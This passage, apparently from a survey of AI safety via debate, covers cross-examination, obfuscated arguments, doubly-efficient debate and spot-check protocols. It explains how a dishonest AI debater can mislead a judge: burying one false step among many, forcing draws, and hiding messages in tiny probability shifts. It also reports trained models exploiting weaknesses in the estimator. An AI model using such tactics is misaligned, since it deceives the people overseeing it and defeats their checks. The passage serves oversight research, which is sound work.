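Without cross-examination, debate can decide only problems in PSPACE. In the halving protocol, this limit arises because a debater must write out the whole state of the computation at each midpoint. If the state is too large to write out, the debater can only describe it, and many different states may fit the description. A dishonest debater can use one state to defend the first half of the computation and another to defend the second. After two rounds, the number of possible readings may be exponential, and the honest debater cannot find the false half with a reasonable number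 of questions.

Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate about one small piece of the computation's state at a time, such as the 5,000th bit of memory at step 700. The copy's most likely answers to all such questions define a complete record of the computation, though nobody writes it down. Because the honest debater can predict those answers, it can repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until one false step remains. That step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If the dishonest debater changes one of them, the honest debater can quote a copy's answer to show the contradiction.

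The same method works for proofs that are too long to write. NEXP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It contains PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is much larger. For example, a map might have 2¹⁰⁰ regions, with a short program that computes which regions share a border. One debater claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The full colouring is too long to list, but if the debater names colours one at a time during the debate, it can make each new colour fit the ones it has already named. A short debate may then never expose a contradiction that is spread over the whole map.

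With cross-examination, the opponent picks two neighbouring regions and asks a different copy of the debater about each. Neither copy sees the other question, so their answers can be reliably consistent only if they follow a colouring the debater had already chosen. If the claim is false, every colouring gives some pair of neighbours the same colour, and an ideal opponent knows which pair to ask about. If the copies choose colours at random instead, the opponent asks several of them about one region until two disagree. If the claim is true, an honest debater can answer from a valid colouring and pass every test. In each case, the judge looks at only a few colours.

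*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) explains that reaching NEXP means that the judge can follow a strategy under which optimal play always produces the right answer. The judge still cannot verify every answer in NEXP, because trusting the result requires knowing that the play was optimal. Real debaters cannot keep a colouring of 2¹⁰⁰ regions in mind. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in a class called MA, which have proofs short enough to write out in full and which a judge can check quickly with the help of random numbers. The gain from PSPACE to NEXP therefore requires debaters more powerful than anyone can build.

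Later theoretical papers also use "cross-examination" for a simpler arrangement, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single step for the judge to check. This is meant to reduce how much the judge reads.

### What the judge has to keep in mind

In a free-text debate, such as the original game of Irving and colleagues, the judge has to remember what each side said, notice which objections went unanswered and decide how much each point matters. Long debates are therefore harder to judge, even when the deciding point is simple.

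In recursive debate, the judge focuses on the last claim, the objection to it and the arguments for each. Without cross-examination, a round is at most about 1,000 characters, or fewer than 200 words. The judge can check earlier rounds for the meaning of a term but does not weigh them again, so even a tenth round adds little to the judge's work.

In exchange, the judge must take much more on trust. The last claim decides the debate only if each split was valid and the debaters pursued the right objections. The judge does not check this, but treats silence as agreement because the honest debater is supposed to have challenged any bad split. Barnes told Filan that a transcript should therefore not necessarily convince anyone by itself. It supports the answer only if all the unchallenged claims were correct. In the primes dispute, the judge never confirms that there are four primes from 11 to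 20.

Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that one debater is completely honest, so a debater caught in a lie loses, and anything both sides accept counts as true. Catching a lie is easier than comparing the strength of two arguments. In later experiments with human debaters, Michael and colleagues dropped the automatic penalty for lying, partly because judges cannot always tell whether a debater has lied. They returned to free text, with quotations from a source that only the debaters could read in full.

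It is also unclear what the judge should conclude when a debater concedes an objection. The instructions said the judge would probably have accepted a conceded objection as valid, but the researchers doubted this. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should try any objection that has a better chance than that, and the honest debater should challenge it only if doing so improves its own chances. A concession may therefore be tactical, so the right interpretation depends on the debaters' strategy, which depends on how the judge interprets concessions.

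### Sub-claims that depend on their context

A judge who sees only one piece of an argument may misunderstand it. Cross-examination restores some of the missing context, but each question and answer is short, and some terms need a lot of explaining. For example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" sounds clear but has up to 16 readings, because it leaves open four choices with two options each. The iceberg may or may not include the air. Its displacement may mean the volume of ice under water or the volume of water that its weight pushes aside, and may or may not include the air it displaces. Weight may or may not take account of the slight lift from the surrounding air. Concepts less familiar to the judge would probably be more ambiguous.

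Sub-claims can also depend on one another. Suppose the dishonest debater's argument needs both A and B to be true. The honest debater knows that they cannot both be true but does not know which is false. If it gives each a probability of 50%, its answers leave out the conflict between them, and a round about A or B alone will not reveal it. Barnes and Christiano let later answers depend on earlier ones. The honest debater can give A a probability of 50% and then say that, if A is true, the probability of B is zero. This preserves the conflict, but only if the debaters carry the earlier answers along with the sub-claim.

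A debater may also refuse to commit to a claim, for example by replying that a question "is framed in the wrong way". Barnes and colleagues argue that the debater should then be unable to rely on that claim later, because its opponent can quote the refusal. They admit that a debater might still get around the rules by mixing evasion and inconsistency. Cross-examination also fails when a dishonest debater answers every question consistently and the honest debater cannot tell which answer is false. The same research programme soon produced arguments of this kind.

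## Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

By the end of 2020, the OpenAI team had rules against evasion, misleading implications and ambiguous terms. A dishonest debater could still win with a long argument that contained a fatal error, because the honest debater could not say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but the errors are in only a few of many steps and neither debater knows which.

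The dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either, so cross-examining a copy of it doesn't reveal the location. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving explained that this way of posing the problem assumes two debaters with similar knowledge, such as copies of one model. Against a much stronger model, an honest debater would also face errors that only its opponent can locate.

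### Obfuscation in the physics debates

The researchers concluded that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published three as tree diagrams, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each tree, a wrong answer rests on the answers to sub-questions, which rest on further sub-questions. In one, a "yes" to each of two sub-questions supports the wrong answer, "It speeds up". The only way to find the flaw was to go through the whole tree, because nobody could tell at the early splits which half contained it.

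Formal logic shows how such an argument works. Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that the water level rises when the ice melts. It picks a statement that nobody can check and that is as likely to be true as false, such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is even". It then asserts two things:

1. The digit is even.
2. If the digit is even, the water level rises.

Together, these imply the conclusion. Exactly one of them is false: the first if the digit is odd, and the second if it is even. (In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.) The honest debater knows that the water level stays the same, but can't use this to decide which assertion to attack. The dishonest debater can defend each assertion by splitting it in the same way, using a new uncheckable statement. After ten levels, the argument has 1,024 steps and exactly one is false, so each step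 is 99.9% likely to be true.

No judge would accept that a digit of pi affects the water level, so the recipe for real debates uses sub-claims that an honest debater might plausibly make. Each should be likely to be true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. It should also help the debater's case if it is false but the judge accepts it. After many such sub-claims, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

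The team looked for a feature that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but two of the candidates also occurred in honest arguments. Honest arguments often don't reflect how the debater reached its belief, because experts use intuitions and shortcuts that they then have to justify to a layperson in some other way. Honest arguments can also be long and be ruined by a single error. Two honest argument trees had about 30 steps each with less than half of the tree written out. At the lowest level, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

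A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether its opponent's argument is obfuscated. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the honest debater to have trouble giving reasons. For example, a physicist who has worked on many similar problems may distrust an approach only because it feels messy.

### The prime factors of a large number

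The standard example of obfuscation depends on the difference between knowing that a number has factors and finding them. If n is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91, the remainder is 64, which proves that 91 is not prime without revealing that it is 7 × 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer. The security of RSA encryption relies on that difficulty.

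Suppose two AI systems debate whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, is prime. The honest debater says that it is composite, and the dishonest debater says that it is prime. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. Nine of these ten claims are true. The honest debater has to choose one to dispute, and the dishonest debater then splits that interval into ten smaller ones. To choose correctly every time, the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048.

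It can therefore only guess, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out. Its chance of choosing the false claim is 1 in 10 at each level, so its chance of doing so three levels in a row is 1 in 1,000. Even with 1,000 independent debates, there would be a 37% chance that none ended at the false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that this makes training impractical, because a model that defends the false answer almost never loses. Three levels would also not be enough for RSA-2048, since each final interval would still contain about 10³⁰⁵ numbers. Narrowing the dispute to a single number that the judge could try as a divisor would take more than 300 levels.

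Barnes and Christiano don't think that this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than finding an error in the proof that the primality test works. The debater's failure to find a factor is then weak evidence, while its failure to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence. The physics arguments offered no such contrast in difficulty. Mathematicians have also believed some incorrect proofs for years, so even experts can overlook an error in an argument that looks honest.

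### The assumption that fails

The case for recursive debate has four premises:

1. If the original claim is false, at least one of the sub-claims is false at every level.
2. The honest debater can tell which one is false.
3. By disputing that sub-claim each time, it leads the debate to a false claim small enough to check.
4. The judge recognises that claim as false.

In the RSA-2048 debate, the second premise fails. The PSPACE theorem guarantees that premise by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, which would let the honest debater factor the number. In the 1,024-step example, debater B could check each midpoint by running the program. But the Miller–Rabin test doesn't reveal a number's factors, so the honest debater can't use it to check a claim about an interval.

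Debate can fail even when the debaters are equally strong. Li and colleagues describe the problem as a dishonest argument that one debater can produce efficiently but the other cannot refute efficiently. Dividing a range into ten parts takes almost no work, but finding the false part may take longer than anyone can wait. Lying is then easier than refuting the lie, which is the opposite of what Irving and colleagues hoped for.

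Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best moves in a debate might be too hard to compute. In the human trials, people could often create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, and make them look like honest play. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This holds when the argument is short, or when it would take many errors to make the conclusion false. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them, because an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step.

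### Why the judge can't reject every unresolved argument

One remedy is to put the burden of proof on whoever makes the argument, so that a long argument loses unless the judge can confirm it. This would stop obfuscation, but it would also let a dishonest debater defeat correct arguments by saying they must contain an error somewhere.

Suppose one argument has 1,000 steps, all of them true, and another has 1,000 steps, one of them false. In each debate, the opponent says that it is sure there is an error but cannot locate it. If the judge checks 100 steps at random, there is a 90% chance that the judge finds nothing wrong with the flawed argument, and it then looks exactly like the correct one. Whatever rule the judge follows in that situation applies to both:

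| If nobody finds an error | Correct long argument | Obfuscated argument | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument's author wins | Wins | Wins | Soundness |
| The argument's author loses | Loses | Loses | Completeness |

Declaring a draw doesn't separate honest debaters from dishonest ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can use obfuscation to force a draw in a debate it should lose.

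In the 2025 discussion, Barnes described obfuscation as a completeness problem, because a developer can always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then loses the correct answers that only long arguments can support. Michael and colleagues propose a similar fallback in which judges decide a debate only when one side has positively proved its case. They acknowledge that this gives up some of debate's power, because an opponent's failure to refute an argument no longer counts in favour of that argument.

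The judge could also check all 1,000 steps, but then there would be no reason for a recursive debate, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human check every line. A reader of the 2020 report proposed a version of this, in which each debater quotes unsupported passages from the other's full written case. One of the researchers replied that this was close to how they would run debates in practice, but that it works only when the full argument is short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate has the same restriction.

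Barnes hoped instead for a protocol that could show whether the debaters *would* find an error if there were one. They probably would in a proof that a primality test works, because they understand the mathematics well enough to tell whether a proposed lemma is right, but they would not in a list of intervals.

### Testing a debater with planted questions

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay, explores one way to build such a protocol. In its model, an AI system uses its own knowledge to answer some questions that a human cannot judge directly, though a longer series of steps would explain each answer to the human. If a computation has 1,000 such steps and each takes 1,000 human-readable steps to explain, a complete explanation has a million steps. In a recursive debate, one debater writes out the 1,000 steps, the other disputes one, and the first explains only that one,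 for a total of 2,000 steps.

The saving disappears if neither debater knows the answers. The model therefore lets the AI system's knowledge return "I don't know" as well as "yes" and "no". A dishonest debater can get "I don't know" for every step and write "yes" or "no" anyway, and its opponent then has to check all 1,000 explanations. The proposal is to catch this bluff with a question whose answer the honest debater has planted:

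1. The honest debater secretly chooses two large primes and multiplies them.
2. It shows the product to a fresh copy of its opponent, which has not seen the debate, and asks whether a certain interval contains a factor.
3. If the copy fails to answer correctly, the honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round. It wins by revealing the factor.
4. If the copy answers correctly, the honest debater has to dispute a step of the original argument instead.

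The secret primes are a trapdoor, meaning hidden information that makes a hard problem easy for whoever has it. An opponent that automatically denies that an interval contains a factor will also deny it for the planted interval. The method works only if the honest debater can create questions with trapdoors and the opponent cannot distinguish them from the questions that arise in real debates.

Some nearly identical problems differ in whether they meet these requirements. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a random-looking output, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards. Suppose the problem is to find an input w that, combined with a given x, produces a given output y. The honest debater can choose x and w at random and compute y, and the result looks like any other instance. But if the output has to be all zeros, the debater would have to find an input that produces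 zeros, which is as hard as the problem it wants to plant. The essay suggests that the freedom to choose the output makes the difference.

The essay also considers the condition that debates feature each question about as often as its opposite, which would make planting easy in many more cases. The honest debater could then generate a random candidate solution and ask whichever of the two questions it solved. For example, any route between two towns on a map shows either that there is a route of at most 100 km or that there is a longer one. However, computers can find the shortest route quickly, but there is no known fast method for finding the longest route that never visits a place twice. The condition would therefore require debaters to answer questions they have no feasible way of solving.

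A commenter raised the more basic objection that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know" to the planted question. The honest debater would then have to show that the planted question was no harder than the ones its opponent claims to have answered. A co-author of the essay replied that they did not know how to formalise this similarity and could not make the protocol work. By then they had found a different protocol with better properties. In the prover-estimator protocol of 2025, the honest debater no longer has to locate the error and only gives probabilities for the sub-claims.

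### How common such arguments are

There is little evidence about obfuscation outside number theory. The main source is the physics trials, which were small, and the researchers did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws in their trees. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) still consider it significant that obfuscation arose naturally in these debates, and they think training could drift towards it in some settings.

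By 2025, Barnes was less sure that the recipe works for any claim. It may fail if the debaters' knowledge has even a little structure, because the dishonest debater has to spread the doubt thinly over many steps, and an opponent who knows something about the subject may be able to identify the weakest one. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in the trials might have chosen the wrong tactics. They could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that no single error would ruin their case.

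Barnes did not expect this to work for everything a model has learned, and gave translation as a counterexample. A model that has learned a language only from texts in that language may be able to translate a sentence correctly, but the translation would be based on patterns across an enormous amount of text, which the model could not turn into a short argument.

Brown-Cohen and Irving give a more everyday example from software, a pull request that puts all the code for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't be sure where, and the author probably doesn't know either. Milder versions of the problem arise whenever someone asks for the best option of some kind, because a debater can offer the best one it has found while knowing that a longer search would probably find a better one. A co-author of the 2024 essay thinks the judge can often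 deal with these milder cases by giving one debater more computing time and then the other, and seeing whether the answer changes. This doesn't help with factoring, where a longer search reveals nothing until it finds a factor.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem in their human debates. However, their questions were about short stories, and debaters could settle many points by quoting the text. They were also testing whether debate can help with supervision, whereas the physics team was looking for strategies that would make it fail.

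Experiments have not settled how often capable AI debaters would use obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models with the prover-estimator protocol, which is meant to prevent obfuscation. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or stopped producing informative debates, so the study provides little evidence on the question. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and wanted datasets designed to provoke it. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and testing whether they are right almost every time rather than whether they slightly beat a baseline.

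## How little of a long argument the judge needs to check

A flaw can stay hidden in a recursive debate because nobody writes out the whole argument. In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023), one debater has to write out every step at the start. The other debater points to a single step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Suppose an AI system has drafted a contract with 2,000 clauses. A law firm checks contracts by having a lawyer read each clause, along with the definitions it relies on, and decide whether the clause says what the client wanted. Debater A claims that the contract passes and writes down an answer for every clause. Debater B disputes the answer for clause 1,312. A lawyer reads that clause and its two definitions, and A wins if the lawyer gives the same answer as A. The lawyer would read the same amount if the contract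 had 200,000 clauses.

### A limit on the honest debater's work

The formal definition limits the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time, and the number of questions the judge asks the human-judgment oracle. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The judge's time may grow in proportion to the length of one question and of the input, and the number of questions should ideally not depend on the length of the computation.

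The new definition requires completeness and soundness to hold when the honest debater has only a modest amount of time, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time. In the original theory, the honest debater needed unlimited time too. The new definition therefore formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that three protocols meet the definition. In the table, T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the memory it uses, l is the length of one question to a person, and K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers. The entries omit constant factors.

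| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full record, one disputed step | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Full record, variable answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The halving protocol, which found the false step among 1,024, becomes doubly efficient when the computation is short enough for the debaters to run. In each round B reruns a stretch half as long as the one before, so for a computation of T steps its reruns add up to about 2T steps. The judge reads the computation's state at every midpoint, so the judge's time depends on how much memory the computation uses.

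If A's full record ends in the wrong answer, at least one step does not follow from the earlier entries it depends on. B finds that step by running the computation, and the judge reads only the step and those entries, not any midpoints. The factor log T is the number of bits needed to name a place in the record, about 20 for a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this procedure as cross-examination.

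Repeatedly halving a million-step computation takes 20 rounds, and A writes 20 midpoints. Writing the full record takes only one exchange, but A has to write a million steps. So when the debaters can write everything out, the judge's work can stay small without many rounds of narrowing.

### Answers that vary from person to person

Both of these protocols assume that a question always gets the same answer. The third uses a random oracle, which answers "yes" to each question with a probability fixed for that question. A states a probability instead of an answer at each step.

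Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's plan is to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks. A statistical analysis of the remaining studies follows. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment, so the debaters proceed as follows:

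1. A states the probability that a person would say the study has a clear flaw, for example 75%.
2. A asks a separate copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a separate copy of A for another. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.80 and 0.55 give 0.35.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, A records "flawed" and leaves the study out. Otherwise A keeps it.
4. B either lets the debate continue or stops it by disputing A's probability.
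5. If B stops the debate, the judge puts the question to many raters. A wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to 75%.

If B never objects, the judge accepts A's final answer. The shared random number prevents A from choosing convenient outcomes, such as keeping every study that favours caffeine and claiming the selection was random. As long as one debater picks its number at random, the shared number is random too. This solves the problem of the dishonest debater reporting 1,024 heads in a row.

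A dishonest debater could still shift every probability by an amount too small for B to prove wrong. The proof therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability that the whole computation ends in "yes" changes by less than K × δ.

K depends on how the procedure combines the answers. Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 questions and passes a contract only if every answer is "yes". If each answer is certain to be "yes", the contract always passes. If each is 99.9% likely to be "yes", the contract passes only 37% of the time, so K is close to 1,000. A procedure that goes by the majority of 1,000 answers, each 90% likely to be "yes", is much less sensitive. A debater would have to shift the probabilities by about 40 percentage points to overturn the result, so K is below 2.5.

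The judge needs a number of answers proportional to K², because telling apart two probabilities that differ by 1/K takes about K² samples. People could run a whole T-step computation themselves by answering at most T questions. The protocol therefore saves them time only if K² is much smaller than T, so K must grow more slowly than √T. For a million steps, leaving out constants, K = 10 requires 100 answers, but K = 1,000 requires a million and saves nothing.

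The constants are very large. Even with K close to 1, the written proof has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question and rule against A if A's probability is off by more than about 0.17 percentage points. A researcher with fewer than 20 million judgments to make would do better to ask people directly. The result shows how the judge's work grows, but any practical version would need a coarser comparison and would give a weaker guarantee. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with somewhat different constants.

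The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time.

Tolerating small errors also lets debaters send hidden messages. In the analysis by Holland and colleagues, a debater can report 75.05% instead of 75% to signal something unrelated to the question, with almost no effect on its chance of winning. A debater reveals very little in each report, but the total information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that the opponent also look for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This limits the hidden messages but doesn't eliminate them, and it gives the judge more work.

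### The price of writing everything down

Obfuscated arguments depend on claims that neither debater can check, such as "this interval contains no factor". In doubly-efficient debate, A has to support such a claim with a record of steps that a person could judge. A could never finish a dishonest argument by trial division that RSA-2048 is prime, because it would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions. If A instead writes out a false run of the Miller–Rabin test, B can repeat the test and find the wrong step. B needs about as much work to find an error as A would need to produce an honest record.

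However, a debater loses if the argument for its answer is too long to write out. The theorems apply only when a person with enough time could verify the answer by reading the entire record. A model that recognises a dangerous clause only from patterns across millions of contracts could not defend a correct warning, even against a weak opponent.

A doesn't need instructions for the whole task. The researcher could ask whether caffeine improves learning and leave A to propose a plan, justify it and carry it out. The record then includes a check of the justification, and B can dispute any step of that check too. The proof assumes that A already has a good plan, and the time limit does not cover the work of finding one.

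The honest debater must also predict accurately how people would answer each question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that this requirement may overestimate what AI systems can do. They leave open whether an approximate model of human judgment would be enough. They also leave open whether another protocol could handle computations that have no readable record of manageable length while still giving the honest debater an efficient strategy.

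### Twenty-three looks at a million gates

The contract example shows that the length of a debate and the amount the judge reads are separate quantities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) measure the amount read with Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. These bits can come from the transcript or the input, and the judge can use what earlier bits revealed to choose the next. The measure puts no limit on the length of the debate.

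The basic result concerns circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one by a fixed rule such as AND or OR. Suppose everyone knows the layout of a circuit with s gates. A claims that the circuit outputs 0 on a certain input, and B claims that it outputs 1.

1. A writes down the value of every gate.
2. B names one gate. It chooses a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs or, if A has written 1 for the output gate, the output gate itself.
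3. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂(s) looks.
4. The judge reads the value of the gate and of its two inputs, which takes three more.

B wins if the value it points to breaks the gate's rule or if the output gate has the value 1. Otherwise A wins. If the true output is 0, A can write the true values, and B has nothing to point to. If the true output is 1, correct values throughout would lead to 1, so A must either write 1 for the output or write a wrong value somewhere. Either way, B has a winning choice.

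The judge takes log₂(s) + 3 looks in total, which is 23 for a circuit of 2²⁰ gates (slightly more than a million). Doubling the size of that circuit adds about a million values to the transcript but only one look for the judge.

The debaters could also narrow the dispute one gate at a time. They would start at the output and take turns choosing which input to follow, until they reached a bit of the original input. The judge would then read every choice, which takes one look per level of the circuit and one for the final bit. This works well for shallow circuits, but a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 levels would take 1,001 looks, compared with 23 for the full record.

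### From circuits to every debate

The same method shortens the judge's work in any debate. At the end, A writes out the calculation that the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and B points to an error in it. The judge then checks one step instead of doing the whole calculation. For a PSPACE problem, this calculation has polynomial size, so the number of looks the judge needs grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input.

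Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove the converse, so the problems that a debate can settle with O(log n) looks are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the algorithm use a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length.

The converse holds because such a judge could inspect only a few places. Each look returns 0 or 1 and can lead to two different next looks, so a judge with ℓ looks can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different places. If ℓ is a constant multiple of log n, this number is polynomial in n. The debaters can therefore skip the rounds that the judge would never read, and the hint can be a polynomial-size table of everything the judge might do.

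Counting the reachable places also gives a lower bound on the number of looks. Some answers depend on every bit of the input, such as whether it contains an odd number of ones. For these, the judge must be able to reach each of the n bits, so it needs at least log₂(n) looks. A judge that chooses its looks at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂(n) − 3.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, the upper bound on the number of looks depends on the size of the judge's calculation. For an input of n = one million bits and a calculation with n³ gates, the method takes about 63 looks. They conclude that an input of this length requires only about 20 looks, however complex the problem, but that figure matches the lower bound, not the upper one. Sixty-three looks is still very few, and it may be possible to do better. Proving that some problem in NP needs at least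 log₂(n) + 6 looks would show that it requires circuits of at least 8n gates, which would improve on the best known bound for an explicit problem, about 5n.

### What one look requires of a person

A bit is a poor measure of human effort. Anyone can read "clause 1,312" in a moment, but deciding whether the clause is acceptable may take an hour. The 2023 model partly accounts for this by counting the length of each question as part of the judge's work. The circuit model does not include human questions, and the paper that introduced it lists them as an open problem, along with the case where the judge is a person or a large language model, whose reasoning the debaters cannot write out gate by gate.

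The assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power matters less for the circuit result than for the extension to PSPACE. A computer can easily evaluate a million gates, so the judge can manage with 23 looks even if the debaters have ordinary computing power. A debate over a hard PSPACE problem requires far more powerful debaters, because the honest one has to play a perfect game before anyone writes out the judge's calculation. Nobody has yet shown that the number of looks stays so low in these debates with realistic debaters.

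Both models also assume that the final check is correct. In the 2023 model, people may disagree, but their typical answer counts as correct by definition. Irving notes that the theory assumes the full, laborious check would give a safe answer if someone carried it out. Adding raters corrects individual slips but not a mistake that most raters make.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead models a person who questions a single AI system and can make mistakes while checking its answers. Each further check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one by mistake. If the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and the checks are independent, a true claim passes all of 20 checks only 67% of the time. Small checks can still be worthwhile if they are much easier than one large check. In a matrix multiplication example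 with assumed figures for mental effort, five small random checks met the error targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort did not.

The judge must also be able to understand the disputed step without reading the rest. In an experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020), experts made true and false claims about film reviews and supported them with sub-claims and quotations. Judges saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as false if any step looked weak. Across 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The verdicts were right 67%, 59% or 55% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the estimates, compared with about 50% for guessing.

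Missing context caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the evidence included the quotation "activists are rich kids angry at their parents". The reviewer was using "kids" as an insult for adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one of the activists had graduated from college. No short quotation could make this clear. Other judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing, and the opposing expert could not point this out because rebuttals could contain only quotations.

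This was not a test of debate, since no opponent chose which step to examine, and a debater who could explain its objection might have prevented many of the mistakes. It does show that a step in an argument about a text may depend on much more than a value in a circuit does, which depends on only two others. If a step depends on the tone of a whole review, the judge has to read the whole review to check it, so checking only one step no longer saves any reading.

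### Why a black-box human calls for a second debater

In classical complexity theory, one debater facing random challenges from the judge can replace two. This follows from the theorem IP = PSPACE, by which a single untrusted debater can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, but will almost always fail to convince it of a false one.

The proof translates logical formulas into polynomials, replacing "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions give the usual logical values when x and y are 0 or 1, and they can also be evaluated at other numbers. For example, xy is 85 when x = 17 and y = 5. The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials, and the judge tests them at random points, where a false polynomial almost always gives a different value from the true one. At the end, the judge has to evaluate the polynomial version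 of the original formula at such a point.

This is impossible if the formula contains a human judgment. Suppose a string of zeros and ones encodes a question that a person can answer, such as "Does this clause conflict with that one?" If the judge replaces the zeros and ones with 17 and 5, the string no longer encodes a question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that the theorem is false when computations can consult a black box. For a randomly chosen black box, a single prover almost certainly cannot cover all of PSPACE.

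Debate does not have this problem, because the debaters choose ordinary zeros and ones and the judge asks a person one ordinary question at the end. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE works for any black box, a property that complexity theorists call relativising.

### Spot checks on a single model

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for cases where one prover is enough. They object that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful. The objection about equal ability has less force against doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater can win against a far stronger opponent. But doubly-efficient debate still needs a truthful debater, because if B doesn't point out an error, the judge accepts A's answer.

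Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can work for every computation that consults a black box. For example, suppose a computation asks people a million different questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. One false answer changes the result, and without an opponent to point it out, the judge has to check every answer.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computation. They call it ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The simplest of their protocols for this case has three stages:

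1. The prover lists every question and answer and sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list. Changing the list later without changing the fingerprint would be computationally infeasible.
2. The prover uses a known cryptographic method to show that the computation gives the claimed result with these answers.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and people answer those questions again.

If ε is 1%, the judge needs 200 answers, whether the computation involves ten thousand questions or ten million. If more than 1% of the listed answers are false, the chance that all 200 look right is at most 13%, and repeating the test lowers it. The guarantee holds only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against unlimited provers, but these take more rounds, and they require asking people more questions when later questions depend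 on earlier answers.

Another of their protocols needs only one question to the black box and works even if the computation isn't robust. It does require the black box's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial, including at points that don't encode ordinary questions. A database can be extended to meet this condition, but there is no evident way to extend a person's judgment in the same way.

Robustness is more plausible for human judgment. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a conclusion means little if one wrong answer can overturn it. But their motivating example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. If one of 2,000 clauses is bad, 200 random checks have only a 10% chance of finding it, whereas in a debate B would point to it.

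Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Simple repetition does not help much with the contract. If nine people judge each of the 2,000 clauses, they give 18,000 answers, but five false answers about the same clause are enough to hide a fault. The computation is therefore robust only to errors in less than 0.03% of the answers, and the judge would need more than 7,200 spot checks. Having one lawyer read every clause would take less work. They leave open how much robustness better forms of redundancy could add, and whether realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

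Their protocols also require the judge to have a description of the computation, even if the judge is too weak to carry it out. Another problem they leave open is how to check an AI system's work on a task that nobody knows how to describe this way.

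## Debating with probabilities: the prover-estimator protocol

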